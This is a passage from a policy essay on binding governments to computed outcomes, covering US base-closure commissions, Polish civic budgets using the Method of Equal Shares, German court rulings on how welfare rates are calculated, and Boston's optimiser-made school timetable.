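The commissions were made up of people, but a council could treat an optimiser's list of schools to close in the same way. It could publish the criteria, forbid changes to individual entries and give itself 45 days to reject the whole list. The council would also have a technical reason to keep the list intact, because removing one school may change which other closures work best.

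Unlike an optimiser, the commissioners visited bases, questioned officials and heard from residents, and they could change the Pentagon's list when they found its case weak. They also checked the Pentagon's comparison of options, which used a costing model called COBRA. Anthony Principi, who chaired the 2005 commission, later argued that the model should have included more of the cost of cleaning up pollution. A council that replaced the commission with an optimiser would need someone else to find such omissions before the 45 days began.

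### Why the closures held and the budget targets did not

The deficit targets required Congress to accept new sacrifices every year, whatever had happened to the economy, and each budget gave members another chance to escape them. Members had to refrain from blocking a list of base closures for only 45 days, after which the Pentagon began moving people and equipment out. Congress could still have passed a law to save a base, but the base's supporters would have needed to win over both chambers and the president.

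Congress could also easily change a deficit target. It raised the maximum deficit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion without taking anything from a particular town. The fast-track rules barred amendments to the base lists, so a member who wanted to save one base had to ask colleagues to save them all.

How the losses were spread probably mattered most. A uniform cut hurt programmes in every district, so nearly every member had a reason to vote for relief. The 1995 list contained 28 major closures, so most of the 435 House members had no major base on it to defend and shared in the savings. A council that wants an algorithm's recommendation to survive should consider how many members would lose from it, as well as how hard it is to repeal.

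A member with a threatened base could testify against the closure, vote to reject the list and tell voters that the commission was responsible. Members had no such outsider to blame for cuts triggered by a missed deficit target, because Congress and the president had written the budget that missed it, and the officials who calculated the cuts worked for them.

### Whether such designs hide responsibility

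Critics think the real purpose of the base commissions was to let members of Congress support closures in general while opposing every closure that affected their own voters, knowing that their opposition would fail. Some members objected at the time that Congress was abdicating its constitutional responsibilities through the legislation.

Supporters can reply that Congress created the process by public vote, with criteria and deadlines that anyone could inspect. A voter in Philadelphia could compare a representative's votes on the 1990 Act and the 1991 list. In every round, at least one chamber also held a recorded vote on the result, which default rules often let legislators avoid.

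This reply is convincing for the base closures, though it does not excuse members who ignored the auditors' warnings. It is weaker for the budget rules. Congress passed both the 1985 Act and the 2010 PAYGO law as part of legislation to raise the debt limit, and has put major waivers in large funding bills, so members decided several unrelated questions in a single vote.

Unlike the formula for House seats, the authority to close bases also expired, so Congress had to vote again if it wanted more rounds. The last authority ended in 2006. The Pentagon asked for a new round in each budget from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. Congress has repeatedly banned the Pentagon from spending money even to plan one.

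## Polish councils bound to the computed result of a public vote

Many Polish municipalities let residents decide part of their spending each year through a civic budget. Residents propose projects, such as a playground or new books for a library, and municipal staff check whether each one is legal and feasible. Residents then vote, and the municipality pays for the winning projects. Kraków built its Wisława Szymborska Park this way. *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025) reports that more than half of Europe's such schemes are in Poland.

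Civic budgets are small next to a city's total spending. Poznań's for 2026 is PLN 31.3 million, or 0.47% of the city's budget, according to Miasto Poznań's *Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2026* (2026). But the council cannot vote the result down, so it has less freedom over this money than Congress had over a list of base closures, which Congress could reject.

### What Article 5a requires

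Under Article 5a of the Municipal Self-Government Act of 1990, a civic budget is an unusually binding form of public consultation. The council must include the chosen projects in the municipal budget, and it may not remove or substantially change them while working on the draft. This comes close to the automatic grade of deference, since the council still votes on the budget as a whole but cannot lawfully reject the winning projects.

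Parliament added these provisions in 2018. It made civic budgets compulsory in cities with county status, which include all the major ones, and set their minimum size at 0.5% of the city's spending. Civic budgets are optional in other municipalities, but the same restriction applies to any that hold one.

The restriction is still in force. Moll (2025) restated it in December. ZPP's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o samorządzie gminnym, ustawy o samorządzie powiatowym* (2026), a September draft bill on the website of the Association of Polish Counties, would amend much of the Act but leave Article 5a unchanged. An earlier draft, ZPP's *o zmianie ustawy z dnia 8 marca 1990 roku o samorządzie gminnym* (2023), would have deleted the paragraphs on civic budgets and let each council decide whether to have a civic budget and how to select the projects. Parliament did not adopt it.

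Councils keep some discretion. They can make minor changes to a project. The ban on removing a project covers work on the draft budget, with no mention of amendments later in the year.

Parliament imposed this restriction on Polish councils, whereas the English council tried to bind itself to Ledger. But Article 5a lets a Polish council decide how the vote is run and how officials calculate the result, as long as the voting is equal and direct. An amendment, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o samorządzie gminnym* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2022), also lets it divide the money into pools for the whole municipality, for parts of it or for projects of different sizes.

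### How the counting rule decides who wins

Almost every city goes down the list of projects from most votes to fewest and funds each one that still fits the budget, according to *Comparison with other voting systems for participatory budgeting*. A large group of voters with similar tastes can therefore win several projects in a row. In Warsaw in 2021, 39% of voters directed 46% of the money to cycling projects, according to the University of Warsaw's science news site, Serwis Naukowy UW. The 4.5% of voters who wanted to modernise a school running track, which would have taken 3.2% of the money, got nothing.

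The Method of Equal Shares, which the Warsaw computer scientist Piotr Skowron helped to develop, first divides the budget equally among the voters. The money is virtual, so nobody actually receives or pays any. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes the procedure:

1. Give each voter an equal share of the budget.
2. Drop every project whose backers do not have enough money left between them to pay for it.
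3. Fund the remaining project with the most votes, and divide its cost as equally as possible among its backers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no project is affordable.

In later rounds, voters who have spent everything no longer count towards a project's votes, and those who can pay only part of an equal contribution count as a fraction of a vote. If two backers of a €25 project pay €10 each and a third has only €5 left, the project has an "effective vote count" of 2.5.

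Suppose that ten voters share a budget of 100.

| Project | Cost | Backers | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Voters 1 to 6 | Funded | Funded; each backer pays 8.33 |
| B | 50 | Voters 1 to 6 | Funded | Not funded; the backers have 10 left between them |
| C | 40 | Voters 7 to 10 | Not funded | Funded; each backer pays 10 |

A and B are tied, so assume A goes first. Under the usual rule, A and B use up the whole budget. Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with 10. A's six backers have 60 in total and spend 50 of it on A. Their remaining 10 stays unspent because B costs 50. C's four backers have 40, exactly enough for C.

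Both counts are correct. The usual rule gives the higher vote total, 12 for A and B compared with ten for A and C. Under Equal Shares, more people get something they voted for, ten instead of six. As with the formulas for House seats, someone has to choose between these measures before the result can be computed.

The basic method often leaves much more money unspent. If C cost 41, its backers would be 1 short and only A would win. The standard remedy, called Add1, raises every voter's share by one unit and repeats the count after each increase. With 11 each, C's backers have 44 and can afford it. Add1 stops when no further project fits the budget, or when the next increase would push spending over it.

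*Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports that, without a completion step, the method spent only 60-70% of the budget in simulations using votes from Warsaw, mainly because some people voted for very few projects. Add1 solves this problem by raising every voter's share, but this makes the method somewhat less equal. Some voters' larger shares pay for winning projects, while others' go unused because they can't afford anything those voters chose.

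### The results in Wieliczka and Aarau

Wieliczka, a town near Kraków, was the first to use the method in a vote, according to AGH University's *How to please voters*. In April 2023, 6,586 residents voted on how to spend PLN 1 million on environmental projects, and they could support as many of the 64 projects as they liked. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023) compared the outcome with what the usual rule would have produced from the same ballots.

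| | Equal Shares | Most votes first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of the projects they voted for | 18% | 28% |
| Winning projects per voter, among those the voter chose | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The usual rule would have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. Equal Shares left out four projects that the usual rule would have funded, with 1,453 votes between them, and funded 11 others with 2,414. Unlike in the example with ten voters, it did better even on total support. This happened because the usual rule does not account for how much of the budget a popular project uses.

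Flis and colleagues include people who developed or promoted the method, so they had an interest in a good result. Their comparison also assumes that residents would have voted the same way under the usual rule.

In Wieliczka, about half the voters, 3,328 people, chose only one project. Add1 had to raise each voter's share from about PLN 151 to PLN 313, so voters had more than PLN 2 million in virtual money for a PLN 1 million budget. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* treats such a large increase as a bad sign because it means some voters had much more influence than others.

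The Swiss town of Aarau held a smaller trial in June 2023, with CHF 50,000 to spend. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. About 1,700 people took part, a third of the target, and only 1,330 of them lived in Aarau, according to the town's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl 2025, in *Stadtidee*). Equal Shares selected 17 projects instead of the seven that the usual rule would have selected. The winners covered every district, whereas the usual rule would have funded only projects in the centre or for the whole town, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) also found that the winners represented a broader range of voters' preferences.

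Winning the vote did not guarantee that a project would be completed. By the end of 2024, the residents responsible had completed nine of the 17 winning projects. Five needed more time, and three had failed, including public bicycle pumps that were too expensive. Staff had also made important decisions before the vote. Residents submitted 161 ideas, but only 33 reached the ballot because the town rejected some and the proposers withdrew or merged others.

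### What a losing project's backers can find out

Under the usual rule, a project loses simply because other projects had more votes and the money ran out, but under Equal Shares it can also lose because its backers supported other winners. Flis and colleagues published the details for three of Wieliczka's losing projects.

| Project | Cost (PLN) | Backers' money at the start | Spent on other winners | Left |
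|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational path in Pawlikowice | 100,000 | about 156,600 | 62,700 | 93,900 |
| "Green lesson" in Mietniów | 50,000 | about 117,500 | 67,500 | 49,998 |
| Eco-playground in Śledziejowice | 74,000 | about 92,000 | 18,700 | 73,300 |

The educational path's backers started with more than one and a half times its cost. But 43% of them had also voted for a more popular scheme to restore green areas, and they contributed PLN 40,000 to it.

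The "green lesson" project was PLN 2 short. One more złoty per voter would probably have closed the gap, but funding the project would have raised total spending from PLN 995,079 to about PLN 1,045,000. Add1 stops before spending exceeds the budget, so the project probably failed because too little real money was left.

These explanations are precise, and residents can check them. The technical report, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023), lists each project's cost, votes and effective vote count. Residents heard a much simpler explanation beforehand. Piotr Faliszewski, one of the researchers, told Radio Kraków, in *W Wieliczce startuje Ekologiczny Budżet Obywatelski "Zielony Milion"*, that a cheaper project needs fewer votes. That is true, but it leaves out the effect of voting for several projects. At the final share of PLN 313 per voter, a project costing PLN 100,000 needed at least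 320 votes to have a chance, yet the educational path lost with about 500.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes an adapted version of the method that a citizens' committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used in 2025 to distribute cultural funding. The project produced "voting receipts" meant to give participants a more personal explanation. A Polish council could provide something similar, though Article 5a does not require it. The article requires a way to appeal if officials keep a project off the ballot, but not if the project loses the vote.

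### Whether voters find the method fair and understandable

People seem to find it easier to like the results of Equal Shares than to understand the procedure. Odermatt and colleagues acknowledge that the method was hard to explain in Aarau. In a survey there, support for using it again averaged 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is only mildly favourable.

In a Zurich experiment, university students imagined living in a city district and voted using six kinds of ballot. According to the AEA RCT Registry, they then assessed simulated results from both counting rules. They considered Equal Shares fairer, and they wanted the money to reach different districts and kinds of project. But the results were hypothetical, and none of the students had spent months promoting a project that lost.

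*Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World* (2023) reports that the method's results barely changed with the type of ballot or when most people did not vote, while the usual rule was highly sensitive to both. This stability is useful when turnout is low, but no counting rule can correct for the absence of a particular group. In Aarau, 91% of those who voted were Swiss nationals, who took part at a higher rate than foreign residents.

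### Who answers for the rule, and whether a council can drop it

The council is accountable for the choice of rule. Polish councils have to publish how each member voted, so residents can see who supported the resolution that set the rule. Councillors choose it before anyone has cast a ballot, unlike the members of Congress who knew in 1941 which state their formula would favour. Councillors may still guess that Equal Shares will help small projects and outlying villages.

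A resolution should specify the variant of the method as well as its name, because different variants can produce different winners. *Gdynia, Checker 1.0, and a few format updates*, published by Pabulib, a public library of civic-budget votes, lists four. Pabulib had to correct its own label for the variant that Wieliczka used. If a resolution leaves the variant open, the staff or researchers who run the program make a choice that belongs to the councillors.

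Świecie, a municipality of 32,800 people in northern Poland, shows how a council can set such details. It adopted Equal Shares for a vote in September 2023 and, partly because of Wieliczka's experience, required everyone to choose at least three projects. According to *Świecie 2023*, it also excluded any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. One project would have taken 48.2% of the money, so it needed about 16.1% of voters to choose it, but only 14.7% did. There were 2,553 valid votes, and 17 of the 22 projects won.

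A council can drop the method the next year, because Article 5a protects the chosen projects but not the rule used to choose them. In June 2026 the council of Włocławek replaced the civic-budget rules it had adopted a year earlier (Rada Miasta Włocławek, *Uchwała w sprawie zasad i trybu przeprowadzenia Włocławskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego*, 2026). A council that regretted using Equal Shares could return to the usual rule in the same way, although it would still have to fund the projects that had already won. A smaller municipality could stop holding civic budgets altogether.

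Few places have switched to Equal Shares, even though Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, found from past votes that it would have produced considerably fairer outcomes. A council that keeps the usual rule may have good reasons, such as wanting to fund large projects or use a count that residents can easily follow. But it can no longer easily claim that the votes alone decided the result. In 2026 Pabulib, which covers 30 cities, added a tool that compares the official winners of many past votes with those that Equal Shares would have chosen. Residents can use it to find projects that lost because of the counting rule, and ask their councillors to defend that rule.

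## The German court ruling that made a parliament explain its numbers

Courts rarely ask a legislature to explain how it arrived at a law. They may strike the law down as unconstitutional, but they normally judge it by what it does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made an exception on 9 February 2010, when it held that the rates of a welfare benefit were unconstitutional because nobody had calculated them properly, even though the judges could not establish that the rates were too low.

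The German judges checked the calculation against the constitution. They could not check it against a statute, as the courts that dealt with Robodebt could, because parliament's own figures were in dispute. Their standard is a useful test of what a parliament would have to show if it took a figure from an algorithm.

### How officials calculated the benefit

The benefit, known as Hartz IV, began in January 2005 for people who could work but had too little to live on. A single adult in western Germany received €345 a month, plus housing and heating costs. Adult partners each received 90% of the €345 (€311), and children under 14 received 60% (€207).

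The €345 came from a survey that the Federal Statistical Office carries out every five years, in which about 60,000 households volunteer to record their income and spending for three months. Officials first removed households on social assistance, because it would be circular to base a benefit on the spending of people already living on one. They then looked at what the poorest fifth of the remaining people living alone spent.

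Officials then decided what share of each type of spending a person on benefits needed, and added up the results. The total from the 1998 survey was DM 630, or about €322. They raised this to €345 in line with the increase in state pensions since 1999.

### What the court found wrong

The judges accepted the survey, the choice of the poorest fifth and the principle of leaving out unnecessary items, but they objected to several of the deductions.

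| Type of spending | Share counted | What officials left out | The court's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and shoes | 89% | Furs and tailor-made clothes, among other things | Nobody knew whether the poorest fifth bought any |
| Leisure and culture | 42% | Part of the spending on hobby goods, which might include gliders and sports boats | Nobody knew whether the poorest fifth bought these either |
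| Housing and energy | 8% | Rent and heating, which the state paid separately, and 15% of electricity | No data supported the figure of 15% |
| Transport | 37% | Cars and motorcycles, including 80% of spending on vehicle parts and accessories | No data supported the figure of 80%, and people without cars may spend more on buses |
| Education | 0% | Everything | Officials had given no reason |

If the poorest fifth spent €50 a month on ordinary clothes and nothing on furs, a 10% deduction for furs would reduce the benefit by €5, and recipients would have to spend less on ordinary clothes. The government conceded at the hearing that the 1998 survey had not recorded such luxuries separately. The court called such deductions "random" estimates and held that without adequate data officials should have made no deduction.

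The link to pensions was also a mistake. Pensions depend on gross wages, contribution rates and the ratio of workers to pensioners, none of which measures the cost of food or electricity. When pensions did not rise in 2004, the benefit did not rise either.

The children's rate had even less justification. Officials had set it at 60% of the adult rate without studying what children need, and they had put babies and 13-year-olds in the same group. The judges wrote that "children are not small adults" and that schoolchildren need exercise books and calculators. The government cited a study of family spending, but it covered families at every income level and divided children into three age groups.

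The labour ministry had since shown that a proper calculation was possible. In late 2008 it used the 2003 survey to divide family spending between parents and children, following a method that statisticians had published in 2002. The result was about €191 a month for children under six and €240 for those aged six to 13. The original flat rate of €207 was more than this method gave the youngest children and €33 less than it gave schoolchildren.

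### What parliament had to show and what it could decide

The court derived a right to a minimum standard of living from the constitution's protection of human dignity and its commitment to a social welfare state. The right covers physical needs and a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. The constitution contains no figure in euros, so judges can reject the amount itself only if it is "evidently insufficient", and they did not think €345 was that low.

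In *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court examined how parliament had calculated the benefit. It asked whether parliament had aimed to secure a dignified existence, chosen a suitable method, gathered the essential facts completely and correctly, and kept every step within justifiable limits and based it on plausible figures. Parliament also had to disclose its methods and calculations while making the law. If it did not disclose enough, the benefit was unconstitutional for that reason alone.

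Parliament could still make value judgments, such as deciding that a dignified life does not require a car. It could also abandon the survey and price a basket of necessary goods, as German officials had done until about 1990. It had more freedom in judging social needs than physical ones. But once it had chosen a method, it needed a factual reason to depart from that method.

The judges gave parliament until 31 December 2010 to set a new amount. They kept the old rates in force in the meantime, because striking them down immediately would have left no legal basis for paying anyone. They ordered no back payments, but they allowed people with unavoidable, recurring special needs to claim extra money at once.

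### The new law and the 2014 ruling

Parliament missed the deadline. Its new Act, dated 24 March 2011, applied retroactively from 1 January. The rate for a single adult, which annual increases had brought to €359, rose to €364.

Parliament now put the calculation in the statute instead of leaving it to a ministry's ordinance. It used the 2008 survey and looked at the poorest 15% of people living alone, instead of the poorest 20%. It left out alcohol, tobacco and cut flowers, and added items such as computers and course fees. For updates between surveys, it replaced the link to pensions with an index weighted 70% to prices and 30% to wages. If prices rose by 3% and wages by 5%, the benefit would rise by 3.6%.

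A Berlin court doubted that the new rates were constitutional and referred them to the Federal Constitutional Court. The €364 figure was exactly what parliament would have reached by updating the 2008 rate in line with pensions, so critics could suspect that ministers had chosen the figure first and fitted the calculation to it.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rates on 23 July 2014. It held that the constitution's requirements apply to the result of the legislative process, not the process itself. Parliament does not have to give particular reasons at a particular time, and members may negotiate and compromise. But realistic and plausible calculations must support the amount, and even a compromise cannot rest on "figures drawn from thin air".

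Under the 2010 ruling, failing to disclose the calculation was itself a breach. Since the 2014 ruling, a government can probably make up for thin reasons by producing a sound calculation later. But the two rulings are closer than they look. The €345 figure had appeared in a bill months before the ministry published detailed reasons for it, and the judges had already decided in 2010 that this order did not matter.

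The court attached warnings to its approval. Parliament had counted only 72% of what the single households spent, which the judges said was at "the very limit" of what the constitution allows. It had included less than €3 a month for all large appliances, so a person would need more than 11 years to save €400 for a washing machine. The court required parliament to address such serious objections when it next recalculated the benefit, and not to wait for the next regular update if prices rose suddenly.

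Later cases have mostly concerned the separate benefits for asylum seekers. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) found those benefits evidently insufficient, after parliament had left them unchanged since 1993. In *Reduced ‘special rate’ of benefits for single adult asylum seekers* (2022), the court reports that it struck down a lower rate for single people in shared accommodation, which was based on the assumption that residents saved money by running a household together.

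In April 2026 the court found some of the amounts for 2018 and 2019 unconstitutional but awarded no back payments, according to the lawyer Volker Gerloff (2026) in *Newsletter-4-2026*. According to a government answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the court accepted the exclusion of spending on courses that do not lead to qualifications. Parliament can therefore leave out some education spending, which it had done in 2005 without giving a reason. The main benefit has so far remained in place, and the Bundessozialgericht (2025), Germany's highest court for welfare cases, dismissed a challenge to the 2022 rate.

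### A benefit rate from a formula, an optimiser or a language model

Suppose the Bundestag wants a new benefit rate for a single adult, and a fixed formula, an optimiser and a language model each recommend €600 a month. The German rulings concern calculations by officials, so applying them to these systems requires inference. The judges would reject €600 if it were evidently insufficient, whichever system produced it, and would otherwise examine the calculation.

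The fixed formula has the best chance, because the existing method is also a fixed formula. But the 2005 rate came from a formula with published percentages too, and it failed because nobody had evidence for some of those percentages.

A formula is also easy to check only if officials publish its inputs. The labour ministry updates the benefit between surveys by regulation, without a vote in parliament, and osna.fm's *Basic Income* reports that the 2026 update left the rate for a single adult at €563. In August, Bertram's *Regelsätze in der Grundsicherung 2027* (2026) reported a complaint that the ministry was keeping details of the next calculation secret. In October, Bertram's *Grundsicherung* (2026) reported that the government planned to change the update formula to save €78 million. The 2014 ruling does not forbid political aims such as saving money, but the new formula would still have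 to keep up with the cost of what recipients need.

An optimiser could search for the cheapest basket of goods that meets a list of requirements, such as enough calories, a telephone and a certain number of bus journeys. The court allows basket methods and does not require the best possible calculation, so parliament would not have to prove that no cheaper basket exists. But the list of requirements contains most of the value judgments that the court reserved for parliament, so members would have to approve that list themselves.

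Minimising the cost also leaves recipients no money to spare. The judges allow a lump sum because recipients can spend less on one thing to afford another, or save for a large purchase. If the cheapest basket costs €560 and only just meets every requirement, a recipient who needs new glasses cannot pay for them without going short of something else on the list. Parliament would have to add a margin, perhaps €40, and justify its size with data on irregular costs.

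A language model might return €600 with several pages of reasons, but those reasons could be false or have played no part in producing the number. Disclosing that a model had drafted the paper would not supply the missing calculation. Since 2014, though, parliament has been able to adopt a figure from any source if a sound calculation supports it, so officials could treat €600 as a suggestion and test it against the survey. If the model instead wrote a program to calculate the rate from the survey, judges could assess that program as a fixed formula.

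This freedom is open to abuse. A minister who had already settled on €600 could ask a language model for a set of exclusions that produces that figure, with a plausible reason for each one. Neither ruling requires parliament to publish the alternatives that officials tried, but a record of them would make such abuse easier to detect.

| Source of the €600 | Could it meet the standard? | Records parliament would need |
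|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Yes, if evidence supports every deduction | The survey results, the reason and data for each exclusion, and the method for annual updates |
| Optimiser | Yes, if members set the requirements and add a justified margin | The objective and requirements, the evidence for them, the prices used, the resulting basket and the basis for the margin |
| Language model | Not by itself | A separate calculation that supports €600, with the same records as for a formula. The request and reply would show only where the number came from |

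### Whether courts should review how parliaments reason

Many lawyers and politicians would object that a parliament has no single line of reasoning for a court to examine. One member may vote for €364 because the survey supports it, and another because the budget allows no more. If judges demand a consistent calculation, they may treat an ordinary compromise as a fault, and voters cannot remove those judges. Egidy explains in *The Fundamental Right to the Guarantee of a Subsistence Minimum* that the 2010 ruling left parliament free to choose the statistical model but required it to use that freedom consistently and transparently, which may be hard for members who change their minds halfway through a negotiation.

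The outcome gives the objection some force. After the government lost the constitutional case and recalculated the benefit, a single adult received €5 more a month. A sceptic could conclude that the ruling did more to improve how the government documented its calculation than to raise anyone's standard of living, although it also created the claim for special needs.

The court required parliament to explain its numbers because a basic right was at stake. The constitution sets no benefit amount, so judges who looked only at the result could intervene only in extreme cases, and parliament could otherwise set the benefit however it liked. Reviewing the calculation gives recipients a claim that a court can test. Recipients also have limited power at elections. ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010* counts about 6.7 million of them, including some 1.7 million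 children, who could not vote.

This answer is persuasive for a benefit that people need to live on, but it does not cover most of what legislatures decide. If the Bundestag adopted a road-building plan produced by an optimiser, the 2010 ruling would give residents little basis for demanding the calculation in court, because nobody has a constitutional right to a minimum number of new roads.

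## Boston's computer-made school timetable and its withdrawal

Nobody has a constitutional right to a particular school start time, so Boston parents who disliked a timetable produced by an optimisation program had to fight it politically. On 6 December 2017 the city's School Committee voted unanimously for a new policy on start times. The district published a start time for every school the next day. On 22 December, after two weeks of protest, the superintendent dropped the new times.

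The mayor appoints the School Committee's seven voting members from a nominating panel's list, according to BMRB's *Opportunity to Serve on the Boston School Committee* (2026). Every other municipality in Massachusetts elects its school committee, according to Boston City Council's *An Act Relative to Reorganization of the Boston School Committee* (2026). Electoral accountability for Boston's timetable therefore rested with the mayor, Marty Walsh. He had won a second term a month before the committee's vote, so the next mayoral election was almost four years away.

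### Why start times affect the number of buses

A Boston school bus carries pupils for one school at a time, but it can make several trips in a morning if the schools start at different times. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and the routes fit together, the same ten buses can serve all three. Moving the last school to 8:30 would require ten more buses, so the district cannot change one school's time without considering the others.

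Boston had used those three start times since 1990, when it planned to rotate schools through them every five years. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the preprint of a paper in PNAS, reports that the rotation never happened and most schools kept the times they were first given. By 2017, 74% of high-school pupils started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to lost sleep and poorer results among teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00.

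The district held a competition to design better bus routes, and Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in autumn 2017. It still saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The team also worked with the district on start times.

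### What the optimiser minimised

For each possible timetable, the optimiser calculated several costs, multiplied each by a weight and added the results:

total cost = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

It then looked for the timetable with the lowest total. The researchers showed how to express many different aims as costs.

| Aim | What raises the cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer buses | Start times that make it hard for one bus to serve two schools in turn |
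| Later starts for teenagers | A high school that starts early |
| Earlier finishes for young children | An elementary school that finishes late |
| Fairness | A gap between two groups of schools in how good their times are on average |
| Less disruption | A school whose start time differs from its present one |

The district had surveyed parents and staff, who generally preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues found that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore pursued broader aims from its public consultation: later high school starts, earlier elementary school starts, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, savings to spend in classrooms, and a fair distribution of these benefits. The model could also take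 the stability of start times into account, but this was not one of the main aims.

John Hanlon, the district's chief of operations, put the number of possible arrangements at 1.8 octodecillion, a 58-digit number. That is about the number of ways to give each of 120 schools one of three start times. The optimiser could not check them all, so it improved one timetable step by step. It picked a school, held every other school's time fixed and gave that school the time with the lowest total cost. It repeated this until no single change helped, then started again from other random timetables and kept the best result.

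This search can miss an improvement that requires two schools to swap times, because moving either school alone may make the total worse. Repeating the search from random starting points worked well on invented districts, but it does not prove that a timetable is the best possible. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for Boston, and the district chose among the results.

### How one weight can change which school moves

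In an invented example, a high school moves its start from 7:30 to 8:30, and one of two elementary schools must take the 7:30 start. Ash School now starts at 8:30, and Birch School starts at 9:30 and finishes after 4:00. Each has 300 pupils. The optimiser adds one penalty point for each extra bus and two for every 100 young children who finish after 4:00. For every 100 pupils whose start time changes, it also adds a disruption penalty equal to the number of hours moved multiplied by a weight.

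| | Ash moves to 7:30 | Birch moves to 7:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra buses | 0 | 2 |
| Children finishing after 4:00 | 300 | 0 |
| Change in start time | 1 hour for 300 pupils | 2 hours for 300 pupils |
| Total with a disruption weight of 1 | 0 + 6 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 |
| Total with a disruption weight of 2 | 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 0 + 12 = 14 |

Birch moves if the weight is 1 and Ash moves if it is 2, though the schools and buses are the same in both cases. The two options tie at a weight of 4/3. Choosing the weight means deciding how much upheaval for one school's families is worth accepting so that another school can finish earlier.

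The result also depends on how officials measure disruption. If they decide that a two-hour change is four times as bad as a one-hour change, Birch's total at a weight of 1 rises from 8 to 14, so Ash moves instead. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, wanted to limit each school's change to one hour from one year to the next. That limit would rule out moving Birch whatever the weights.

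### What the district proposed

The new times would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. But 84% of the city's 125 schools would have had to change their times, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The median change was one hour. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five would have opened at least two hours later.

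*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* gives a predicted saving of $12 million a year, on top of the savings from the new bus routes. Bertsimas and colleagues give a figure of up to $18 million.

Accounts differ on what the committee approved. Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018* describes a vote to adopt the schedule, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues describe a policy that all future start times should optimise the agreed criteria. The second account fits events better, because the list of times came out after the vote and the superintendent later withdrew it without another vote. If that account is right, the members committed to aims before families could see what those aims meant for each school.

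### The dispute over work, childcare and fairness

Parents objected mainly that early finishes would disrupt their working day. Mendell Elementary would have let children out at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, an attorney whose wife also worked, told WBUR that his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school. After-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month. A petition against the changes gathered almost 9,000 signatures.

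Some protesters blamed the algorithm, with signs reading "Families over algorithms". The Henderson School teaches pupils with serious medical needs alongside other children. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, but the timetable would still have moved the Henderson's start from 8:30 to 7:15.

Leslie Candy, a Henderson parent, asked whether anybody had considered taking the school out of the plan. The district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but offered no way to have a single school's time reconsidered.

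On the day of the withdrawal, Joi Ito of MIT and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts published an article arguing that officials, not the algorithm, had set the priorities. Martin similarly told Education Week (2019) that the algorithm could show trade-offs but could not make a political decision. They were right about who was responsible, but the Henderson parents' complaint still stands, because officials could have checked the list for schools that needed an exception before publishing it.

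Superintendent Tommy Chang replied that the old timetable was itself unfair. Under it, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils, according to WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). The new plan would have closed the gap by raising the share starting before 8:00 to just under half in each group.

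The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two other groups rejected this measure of fairness. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so the same change would hurt them more.

Accounts differ on who would have gained. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, more than before. QUEST, a parents' group, read the district's analysis the opposite way. Its *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* lists all four groups as losing starts in that hour. QUEST's reading fits the elementary schools better, since the NAACP's statement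 says more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would have started outside that hour.

Ito reconsidered his view after meeting the researchers. He recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that nearly all the protesters in a photograph were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. He came to think that the plan was better for most people and that families who liked it had probably paid less attention. The NAACP also opposed the plan, so the objections did not come only from privileged parents, but the size of a protest is still a poor measure of what all families want.

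### Who answered for the timetable

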